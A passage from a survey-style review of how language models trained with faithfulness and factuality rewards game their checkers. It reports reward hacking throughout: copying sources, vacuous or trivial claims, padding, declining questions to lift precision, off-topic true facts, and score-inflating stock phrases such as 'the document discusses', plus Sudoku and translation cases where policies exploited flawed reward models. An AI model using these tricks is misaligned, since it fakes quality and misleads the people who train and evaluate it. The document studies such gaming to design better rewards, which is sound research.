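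Pham and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if every sentence declines to answer. So an apology followed by one empty sentence doesn't count, although it may be no more useful than a refusal.

Refusing no longer improves the score once the score includes the number of correct claims. Luo and colleagues evaluated answers with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against web searches. Its final score combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to the number expected. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong cut its average score on five benchmarks from 65.6 to 30.2. The score gives no credit for declining a question the model would have got wrong, so this drop doesn't show that the abstentions were mistaken.

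### Trivial and repeated claims

Longer answers can also be nearly empty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, studied metrics that split an answer into short claims and report the share that an outside source supports. They point out that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. Adding trivial claims also raises the score of an answer that contains errors. A biography with ten claims, five of them false, scores 50%, and 20 trivial truths would raise that to 83%.

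To test how easily a model could exploit this, the researchers wrote a few biographies by hand in two bad styles, one uninformative and the other repeating easy facts or listing alternatives for uncertain ones. They used these examples to generate more text in each style, then trained Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to imitate it. The prompt was the standard request for a biography, so only the training text was unusual.

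The table shows factual precision for two subjects. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE checks them against search results. The rows marked "with Core" use the correction described below.

| Subject and metric | Ordinary Mistral | Uninformative Mistral | Repetitive Mistral | Uninformative GPT-2 | Repetitive GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
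| Biographies, FActScore with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |
| Medicine, SAFE with Core | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On biographies, GPT-2 writing platitudes scored 28 points higher than Mistral writing normally. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. The gain was smaller or absent in medicine, where Mistral's ordinary answers already scored over 80%.

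In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took good biographies and changed each supported claim into a false one with probability one half. They then merged the claims back into a summary and appended filler sentences from the trained models. With enough filler, the altered biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals.

Their correction, Core, selects which claims to count. It starts from a list of stock claims that are true of nearly everything in the domain, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. Each claim c in the answer then gets a weight:

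weight(c) = lowest value, over the stock claims h, of −log P(c | h)

P(c | h) is an NLI model's estimate of how likely c is, given h. "Biden is a human" is almost certain given that Biden is a person, so its weight is close to zero. A claim about where he was born would have a much higher weight. Core then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight such that none entails another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. Claims that follow from the stock list don't count.

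The weights also help against answers that list every possibility. A model that can't determine how a coin landed could state both "heads" and "tails", and one of the two claims would be correct. Core would select the combined claim that the coin landed heads and tails, which is false, so the precision would be 0.

With Core, the damaged biographies never scored higher than the originals, and neither bad style scored higher than ordinary text in any of the tested domains. However, Core measures precision, so an answer with a single specific, correct claim scores 100%, and short answers are not penalized. Core also depends on a stock list that suits the topic. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained models to write badly, so their experiments show that such text scores well. They don't show that a model would learn to write this way when trained for a high score, but the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B's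 answers into stock sentences under plain GRPO shows that this can happen.

### "May", attribution and disclaimers

A writer can hedge with a word like "may", attribute a statement to someone else or add a disclaimer. Each affects entailment differently.

Adding "may" to a sentence usually weakens it. *A Modality Lexicon and its use in Automatic Tagging* (2014) describes a common analysis in which "John might go" means that John goes in at least one possible world. If the actual world is one of the possible worlds, whatever is true is also possible, so a source that entails a statement also entails the version with "may".

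A hedge can also make an invented claim harder to catch. The bridge article doesn't mention what caused the cracks, so "Heavy lorries may have caused the cracks" doesn't contradict it. The sentence is true if "may" only means that the source doesn't rule something out, but unsupported if "may" means that the source gives some reason to think so. A checker that used the first reading would accept almost any invented claim with "may" in it.

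Even a supported hedge can mislead. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) calls modal verbs such as "may" "anti-knowledge markers" because people use them when their evidence doesn't settle a question. Someone watching the rain would not say that it may be raining. "The council may have voted to close the bridge" follows from the article, but it suggests that the vote is in doubt. A checker that tests only for entailment would have no reason to reject it.

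In other cases the hedge is accurate. If the engineers had said that the cracks may spread, "The cracks will spread" would be unsupported. "May" can also express permission, as in "Pedestrians may still cross". Changing this to "Pedestrians might still cross" turns the permission into a guess.

Attribution works differently because it changes what the sentence is about. "Engineers say the bridge is unsafe" and "The bridge is unsafe" are separate claims, and neither entails the other. If the source only reports the engineers' opinion, a faithful summary needs the attribution. Attributing an invented detail to the source doesn't make it faithful, since "The article says that all five supports are cracked" is false if the article doesn't say that. A model can avoid this risk by using a verb that names a topic without reporting what the source says about it, as in "The article discusses the condition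 of the supports", which is true however many are cracked.

Disclaimers such as "This summary may not cover every detail" describe the answer or its writer. The source normally contains no information about either, so a strict checker should label them neutral, which counts as unsupported. A disclaimer could therefore lower a sentence-level reward. A metric that first extracts verifiable claims would probably ignore disclaimers, so the model could add them without lowering its score.

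Few researchers seem to have measured how faithfulness checkers score these hedges. The closest evidence is on how language models handle modal language in general. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models could generally infer "not must" from "might not" and the reverse, but that almost all of them, including the best performers, accepted two other modal inferences that are clearly invalid. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) tested models on passages with "may", "might" and "could", and reports that they struggle with hypothetical statements. These weaknesses could lead a checker to accept bad hedges or reject good ones.

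Human annotators can treat hedged statements as a separate category. *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) is a dataset for judging whether the events in a text happened. Its annotators label an event as merely possible if the text presents it with "may" or "might", or through the subjective view of someone in the story. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" cannot record that distinction. The revision experiment by Luo and colleagues included softened claims, but it doesn't separate the effect of softening from that of deletion.

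### True statements that don't answer the question

A reward for the number of supported claims would discourage short and empty answers, but a model can also supply facts that nobody asked for. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to answer factual questions from memory. The checker was a faster version of VeriScore, which looks for evidence with Google Search. The reward therefore measures agreement with the web and not with a supplied source. It still resembles a faithfulness reward, because its main term is a share of supported claims. The full formula is

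reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [answer preferred to the base model's]

F is the number of supported claims in the answer and T is the total number of claims. The first term is a slightly adjusted precision, and the second rewards detail. The bracket in the third term is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the model before this training, and 0 otherwise. The judge considers general quality as well as relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

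The researchers added the relevance term after seeing a model go off topic without one. When asked who Leon Wildes is in an early experiment, the model said that he is an immigration attorney, that specific details about his work were not readily available, and that it could provide more information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but only one sentence was about Wildes. In the extreme, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and still score well on both precision and detail.

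The ablation compares models trained with different combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each model's answers with the base model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
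| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. The number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0. In this experiment, the model gamed the reward by giving less relevant answers rather than shorter ones. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the model had added correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

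The way precision is calculated may explain why the answers didn't get shorter. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores only 1/2, about the same as the base model's average of 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims would score. Thirty correct claims score 30/31, or 0.97. The sentence-level reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding* has no such adjustment, so an answer consisting of one supported sentence earns the maximum.

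The effect of the detail term is harder to interpret. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, compared with the 0.1 available for relevance in other runs. Because this gain is so small and the table has one result for each combination, some of the difference between the second and third rows could be chance variation between training runs. The pattern is clearer with ten times the weight on detail, where supported claims rose to 44.2 and the win rate fell below 50% even with the relevance term in place.

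Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% with little loss of precision. Some of that improvement is expected, because the relevance term rewards the model for beating the base model, and the win rate measures the same thing with another judge. The training judge was a small Llama model and the final judge was GPT-4o, so the improvement was at least not limited to the judge used in training. The study had no human ratings, and language models that judge answers have their own biases.

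Li and colleagues got the opposite result. When they added the number of claims to a precision reward, the win rate on one benchmark rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. The two studies differ in models, rewards and judges, so the reason for the opposite results isn't clear. An extra fact is more likely to help when the model still has something relevant to add.

When the source is supplied, the model can draw on fewer irrelevant facts, but long passages still contain many. If asked why the council closed the bridge, the model could describe the free bus instead, and the source would support every sentence.

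### Offline training and length-matched pairs

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also tried offline training, in which the examples are fixed before training begins. In the first stage, the base model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. The win rate was 51.0%, so GPT-4o did not penalize the missing facts when judging the answers.

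The second stage used DPO on pairs of answers to the same question. The more factual answer in a pair is often the shorter one, because it lacks the other's false statements. DPO can exploit this and teach the model to write much shorter answers. The researchers therefore kept only pairs of similar length:

|1 − (length of preferred answer / length of rejected answer)| ≤ 0.1

The preferred answer's precision also had to be more than 0.1 higher than the other answer's. After this stage, precision was 67.8% and the number of supported claims was 25.7, slightly more than the base model's. The researchers found the length restriction helpful, but without results for unmatched pairs, we can't tell how much of the recovered detail came from the restriction.

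But the win rate fell to 37.8%. The online model trained with precision and relevance had almost the same precision, 68.1%, and won 54.4% of comparisons. Two answers of equal length can differ greatly in how well they address the question, and the rules for choosing the pairs didn't account for this.

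## Text that makes a checker accept unsupported claims

Copied, vague and off-topic sentences score well because the source supports them. A model can also score well with unsupported text if the checker wrongly accepts it. Every checker makes such errors, and random ones do little harm in training because they cancel out. Systematic errors are harmful because a policy can learn to write text that triggers them.

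### Cues that checkers learn from their training data

A checker learns from labelled examples, and any feature that tends to accompany the label "entailment" can influence its verdicts. Word overlap is the best-known case. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test set for whether NLI models rely on word overlap, and describes three rules of thumb that a model could learn. The table's last two columns count the examples that fit and contradict each rule in the training data of MNLI, a standard NLI dataset.

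| Rule: a premise entails... | Wrong inference that follows from the rule | Fit | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

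Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. Even the 261 exceptions teach a model little about word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with another crude rule about the word "not".

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including versions of BERT and ESIM, two models that Falke and colleagues used to rerank summaries. All four did well on the MNLI test set, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the HANS pairs where the rules fail, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on "if" clauses, recognizing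 49% of the time that the premise doesn't assert them.

The training data seems to be a large part of the cause, since adding examples like those in HANS reduced the errors. Later checkers were trained on more varied data, so these accuracies don't apply to them, but the type of mistake is easy to recognize in summaries. In the invented bridge example, the subtly wrong summary omits "two of" from the source's sentence, so it says that engineers found cracks "in its five supports". All the remaining words match the source.

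Other cues are in the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, another large NLI dataset, and their writing habits give clues to the labels. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, and the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. Even without the premise, a reader could guess that the hypothesis with a motive is the less certain one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier trained only on hypotheses labelled SNLI and MNLI far more accurately than always choosing the most common label would. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extends the test to ten datasets and recommends it for all new ones.

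Having language models write the examples doesn't remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers given only the hypotheses reached accuracies of 64% and 72% on SNLI, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that examples written by GPT-4 may contain cues similar to those in SNLI.

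Phrases that look entailed to a checker regardless of the source are especially useful to a policy because the same phrase could raise the score of every answer, whereas exploiting word overlap requires adapting the text to each source.

### How combining scores hides an error

Errors can also get through because of the way a metric combines its scores. The faithfulness reward R is an average over sentences. If an answer has n sentences and k of them are unsupported, R = 1 − k/n. Adding m supported sentences changes this to

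R = 1 − k / (n + m)

The error remains, but it now counts less. The table shows this for answers about the bridge, assuming the checker judges every sentence correctly.

| Answer | Supported sentences | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close to cars from 1 May. Repairs will take eight months. | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same answer plus two sentences copied from the article | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
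| The bridge will close to cars from 1 May. | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge will close to cars from 1 May. Repairs will take eighteen months. | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |

An answer with one false sentence scores 0.95 once filler brings it to 20 sentences, because 19 of the 20 are supported. This is how filler let the damaged biographies in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues score higher than the originals. Deleting the false sentence would raise the score more, but padding works even if the model can't identify that sentence.

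Taking the minimum sentence score instead of the average makes padding useless, but it also means that one wrongly rejected sentence determines the whole answer's score. If the checker rejects 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, a flawless ten-sentence answer gets full marks only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with 95% for a flawless one-sentence answer. The minimum therefore favours short answers even more strongly than the average does. It also gives no credit for correcting one of two errors. If every answer in a GRPO group contains an error, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group.

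Many metrics also compare a claim with each part of the source and keep only the highest score, like the score that Falke and colleagues used for reranking. AlignScore does this with chunks of the document (You and Guo, 2025, *PlainQAFact*). One wrong match is then enough to pass a false claim. Suppose the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a given false claim against any single chunk. With 30 chunks, the chance of at least one wrong match is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰), and with 100 chunks it is 63%. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are probably too high, but the risk grows with the length of the source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that weaknesses already seen with short documents persist with long ones and are often worse, though it also points to other difficulties, such as evidence scattered across the document.

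### Harmless edits and empty phrases

The most direct test of whether text can game these metrics is *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), which examines six of them. SummaC-Conv combines NLI scores, and QuestEval compares answers to questions. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically for evaluation. ChatGPT-DA prompts a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to rate a summary's consistency with its source.

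They first sorted summaries by how well a small neural network could predict the human verdict from surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words and the degree of compression. A summary counted as easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium if the network was uncertain. All six metrics separated supported from unsupported summaries best among the easy cases and did much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined most sharply.

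The method itself causes some of that decline. If annotators mislabelled an obvious case, the network's prediction would contradict the label and the case would probably be grouped with the hard ones, where even a perfect metric would seem to fail. Comparing the metrics with each other is more informative, because they were all scored against the same labels.

Ramprasad and Wallace then measured how each metric responds to changes in a summary. They used summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and then corrected with as few edits as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve their accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or substituting synonyms. These rewrites should hardly affect the score.

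Only ChatGPT-DA consistently distinguished the two kinds of change. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores rose little or not at all after corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck scores often fell when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a negation, such as replacing "mistakenly believed" with "did not realize". In one variant, the model added an irrelevant but accurate sentence from the source to the unfaithful summary. For every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the summary did. A metric that averages over sentences will respond this way, and the result confirms that dilution works in practice. The researchers only spot-checked the rewrites, so some of the smaller score changes may reflect rewriting errors.

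Researchers tried to game the metrics. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common there, such as "the document" and "document discusses". These pairs led them to test the fragment "the document discusses". They also tested a sentence that asserts its own faithfulness: "The summary entails the information the document discusses." The wording varied slightly between metrics.

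SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries from models like GPT-4 and those from much smaller models. A weak summarizer could therefore outrank a strong one on a leaderboard based on one of these metrics by adding a stock phrase to its summaries.

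The table shows examples that Ramprasad and Wallace selected for their large effects. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the simple average of the two separate scores.

| Metric | Summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
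| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as 'structural memory.' | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average, so in those two examples the phrase seems to work only by dilution, as an extra "sentence" that the metric accepts. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is higher than the average, so dilution can't be the only cause.

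The effect on training would depend on how the reward uses the checker. In the MiniCheck example, a reward with a threshold of 0.5 on the combined score would still reject the summary, which scores just below it at 0.49. A reward that checks each sentence separately would count the phrase as supported and give the summary 0.5 instead of 0.

Disclaimers can have a similar effect, although a strict checker should reject them. Ramprasad and Wallace found that qualifiers such as "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ" could inflate scores on most of the specialized metrics.

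One objection is that the metrics were not designed for such input. They were trained on ordinary summaries, so their scores for a sentence fragment may reveal little about how they score real summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that researchers present these metrics as measuring consistency for any document and summary, so it isn't clear which inputs would fall outside their intended range. The objection has some force when the metric evaluates an ordinary summarizer, which is unlikely to write these phrases. It is much weaker when the metric serves as a reward, because training changes what the policy writes and may lead it to produce text unlike the checker's training data.

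### Reversed meanings and copied wording

Earlier studies found related weaknesses in older checkers. *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2021) measured how well six checkers judged automatically altered sentences. It applied four kinds of alteration to six collections of sentences, producing 24 test sets.

Checkers often miss errors made by replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite. When Chen and colleagues altered sentences taken directly from the articles in this way, the six checkers caught only 12% to 35% of the false versions. On a set of machine-written summary sentences, FactCC judged 86% of the originals correctly but caught just 13% of the reversed ones. Mislabelled examples can't explain such low figures, because a manual check found that over 90% of the altered sentences were labelled correctly. FactCC also made this kind of mistake on real summaries.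 For example, it accepted the claim that a Japanese court had ordered the restart of two nuclear reactors, although the article reported that the court had halted plans to restart them.

A reward based on such a checker does harm by failing to discourage accidental word reversals. A policy gains nothing by reversing a word on purpose, since the correct sentence would have passed too.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed the weakness they had found. Adding about 35,000 altered examples to the training data of a FactCC variant raised the share of reversed article sentences it caught from 27% to 86%. But these examples were altered in the same ways as the test sentences, so the result doesn't show that the checker would catch other kinds of false sentence.

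In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) measured how closely metrics follow surface features. On summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments of faithfulness and 0.59 with density, a measure of how long the copied fragments are. For DAE, a checker that judges grammatical links between words, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Copied text is more faithful on average, so a good metric should correlate with density to some extent. But density correlated with the human judgments only about as strongly as DAE did, so DAE's correlation with density was about twice that of the human judgments.

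This matters most when the systems being compared all copy little. The table shows how often each measure matched human judgments of which of two systems was more faithful. The last column covers only systems that copied little and received high human ratings.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
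| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, measuring how much a system copies worked slightly better than either checker. In the harder group, all three did worse than chance. That group is small and its human ratings are close together, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

For the metric in the last row, Durmus and colleagues trained a checker alongside a second component meant to predict density from the checker's internal representation of the text. They adjusted the representation to make this prediction fail while keeping it useful for judging faithfulness. A checker based on the same language model but without this training scored 77.9% and 27.7%.

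The same study found that metrics for chatbot responses also tend to follow length and perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable to a language model. On one set of conversations, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the trained metrics did, although it ignores what the other speaker said.

Research on automated fact-checking treats such weaknesses as openings for an attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 survey, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues group attacks by whether they alter the claim, the evidence or both. They conclude that many systems rely on shallow cues and that even checkers based on large language models remain vulnerable to minor edits. A policy that writes from a fixed source can change only the claim. It also benefits only from errors in which the checker accepts an unsupported claim, whereas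 many attacks aim to get a true claim rejected.

### Language models as judges

ChatGPT-DA was the most robust metric in the study by Ramprasad and Wallace, and the added phrases hardly changed its scores. But it sometimes relied on facts learned in training instead of the source. The researchers tested this with a dataset of Wikipedia facts, each paired with an altered version and a document rewritten to support that version. If the rewritten document gives the wrong city for someone's birth, for example, a faithful summary must repeat the wrong city.

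When the document agreed with the real facts, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the document contradicted them, this rose to 3.1%, and the average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims shrank. That error rate is still low, and most sources don't contradict well-known facts. The risk is greater with fiction, disputed claims or recent events that the judge's training data doesn't cover. A policy could also learn to add true background that the source doesn't contain, because the judge may accept it, much as the reward model used by Roit and colleagues accepted unsupported names.

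Strong language models do not always keep their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, challenged the verdicts of nine frontier models on 14 tasks, such as judging toxicity or detecting AI-written text. The models reversed 25% to 71% of their verdicts in response to fixed objections, and 62% to 91% when another language model tried to persuade them. The reversals almost always lowered overall accuracy. None of the tasks tested faithfulness, and a summarizer normally can't argue with its judge. But a policy can include comments on the quality of its own text, which may influence a judge in a similar way.

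*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) looks for short token sequences that reverse a judge's yes-or-no verdict. It searches the judge's own next-token predictions to find sequences that a policy could plausibly write during training. Earlier attacks often used strings of gibberish that a real policy would almost never generate.

### How training amplifies small errors

The phrases and altered sentences above all came from researchers. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a policy would find such errors by itself, by training reward models with known flaws and then using them to train policies.

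Their clearest experiments use Sudoku, because a program can check whether a solution is valid. The policy receives the beginning of a grid as a row of numbers and has to complete it. The reward is a classifier's estimate of whether the finished grid is valid. In one experiment, the classifier's training data contained a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

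The classifier was 99.3% accurate on ordinary test data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and the average reward was above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. An error in 0.05% of the labels caused this failure. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, solved 74.7%.

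The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the starting model writes a certain pattern in one text out of 1,000, and the reward model wrongly gives those texts 1.0 and all others 0.2. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the pattern by exp(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2,980, so the best policy uses it in 75% of its texts. Testing the reward model on samples from the starting model would barely detect the error, because only 0.1% of those samples contain the pattern.

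This can also happen when the labels are correct. In another experiment, nearly all the invalid training grids repeated a number among their last nine, so they were easy to recognize by the repetition. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy. Early in training, the policy mostly wrote grids without such a repetition. They earned an average reward of over 0.98, but 92.8% of them were invalid. In a third experiment, all the training grids ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in other numbers. After training, fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid.

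Pang and colleagues saw the same behavior in translation from Chinese to English. Their reward model was trained on expert annotations to predict which words in a translation were free of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one. In another run, the policy kept inserting the word "conduct". Where the source said that countries had found evidence of Zika transmission, the policy wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". The word made up 0.01% of the annotated text, but the experts had marked about 95% of its uses as error-free. The researchers suspect that if one such word were suppressed, the policy would start overusing another.

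In another experiment, a summarizer was trained with a faithfulness classifier as the reward, using data from the AgreeSum project. The classifier was 79% accurate, and every summary in its training data was at least seven tokens long. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries were at most two tokens long. This is partly a shortcut, but the classifier had also never been trained on summaries that short, so its high scores were unreliable.

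These experiments used small models, and the researchers designed the flaws in the Sudoku classifiers themselves. They set out to show that policies can exploit rare errors, not to estimate how often this happens. All the experiments used a KL penalty. In a further translation experiment, the reward model failed to penalize repetition in long texts, and even a strong KL penalty didn't stop the policy from repeating itself.

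*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a case with a much larger judge. While a model was being trained on reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each of its answers with a reference solution. The policy ended up writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge kept marking as correct. Nobody had planted this flaw, and training alone led the policy to exploit it. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier also credited more and more criteria that stronger judges rejected.

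There is less evidence of such behavior for entailment rewards on text written from a source. The policies that Pham and colleagues trained mostly learned to write copied, short or vacuous text, which the checker was largely correct to accept. The researchers also used Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in training, to judge the sentences that the policies wrote in their own words. After GRPO training with a KL penalty, the average share of unsupported sentences across five sets of questions fell for all four models, including from 17.9% to 12.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the policies had mainly learned to write unsupported claims that the checker accepts, this share should not have fallen under an independent judge. However, some of the fall may reflect fewer risky sentences, and the judge and the checker could share some weaknesses.

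Shortcuts may have dominated because a model copies a sentence or leaves out a detail in almost every batch of samples, whereas it can exploit a checker error only after producing the right text by chance. That text can be common, though. "The document discusses" is an ordinary way to begin a summary, so a policy could easily produce it and be rewarded. None of the experiments with entailment rewards described so far reports a policy that learned to exploit a checker error this way.

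## Penalties and reward designs meant to stop the gaming

Researchers have tried restraining the policy with a penalty, adding a reward for doing the task well, withholding partial credit, and changing which sentences earn credit. Most of these remedies discourage one way of raising the score but leave others open, so a fair test must also cover the shortcuts that a remedy doesn't target.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

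Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when a KL penalty is enough to keep a flawed reward from doing harm. They write the reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X:

U = V + X

The answer depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability F(t) of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a policy raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise leaves its behavior alone. This adds about 1 or more to the average reward, since 1/t × t = 1, and costs roughly

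KL ≈ (1/t) × log[(1/t) / F(t)]

If F(t) is 1/t³, a heavy tail, the penalty is 0.09 for t = 100 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can raise its average reward without limit, at almost no penalty, by producing ever more extreme outputs ever more rarely. If F(t) is e^(−t), a light tail, the penalty stays close to 1 however large t is. When errors cause the heavy tail, the extra reward can come with no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

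A faithfulness reward is safe from this particular failure because it has an upper bound. The share of supported sentences can't exceed 1, and the logarithm of the entailment probability, which Roit and colleagues used, can't exceed 0. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure. Even reward models without such limits may be safe in practice. The two that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have mostly light-tailed rewards. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only text so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would result in a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

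Kwa and colleagues also prove that quality can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Shortcuts violate the second condition, because the metric overrates empty sentences, which are of little use. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only texts of middling quality have any error. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a middling text with a large error than from an excellent one, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality.

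### KL and copy penalties in practice

Pham and colleagues tested two penalties on Qwen3.5-9B. One was a KL penalty with β = 0.04, the usual default for GRPO. The other, the copy penalty, changed the reward to

R − λ × (copy share of the answer)

They set λ to 0.071, the gap in support between copied and authored sentences in this model's own samples, so that copied sentences would on average earn no more than authored ones. The table compares the results on ASQA with the earlier ones for the untrained model and plain GRPO.

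| Training | Reward R | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The KL penalty prevented the collapse into short copied answers. Copying stayed at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and the model declined more than twice as many questions.

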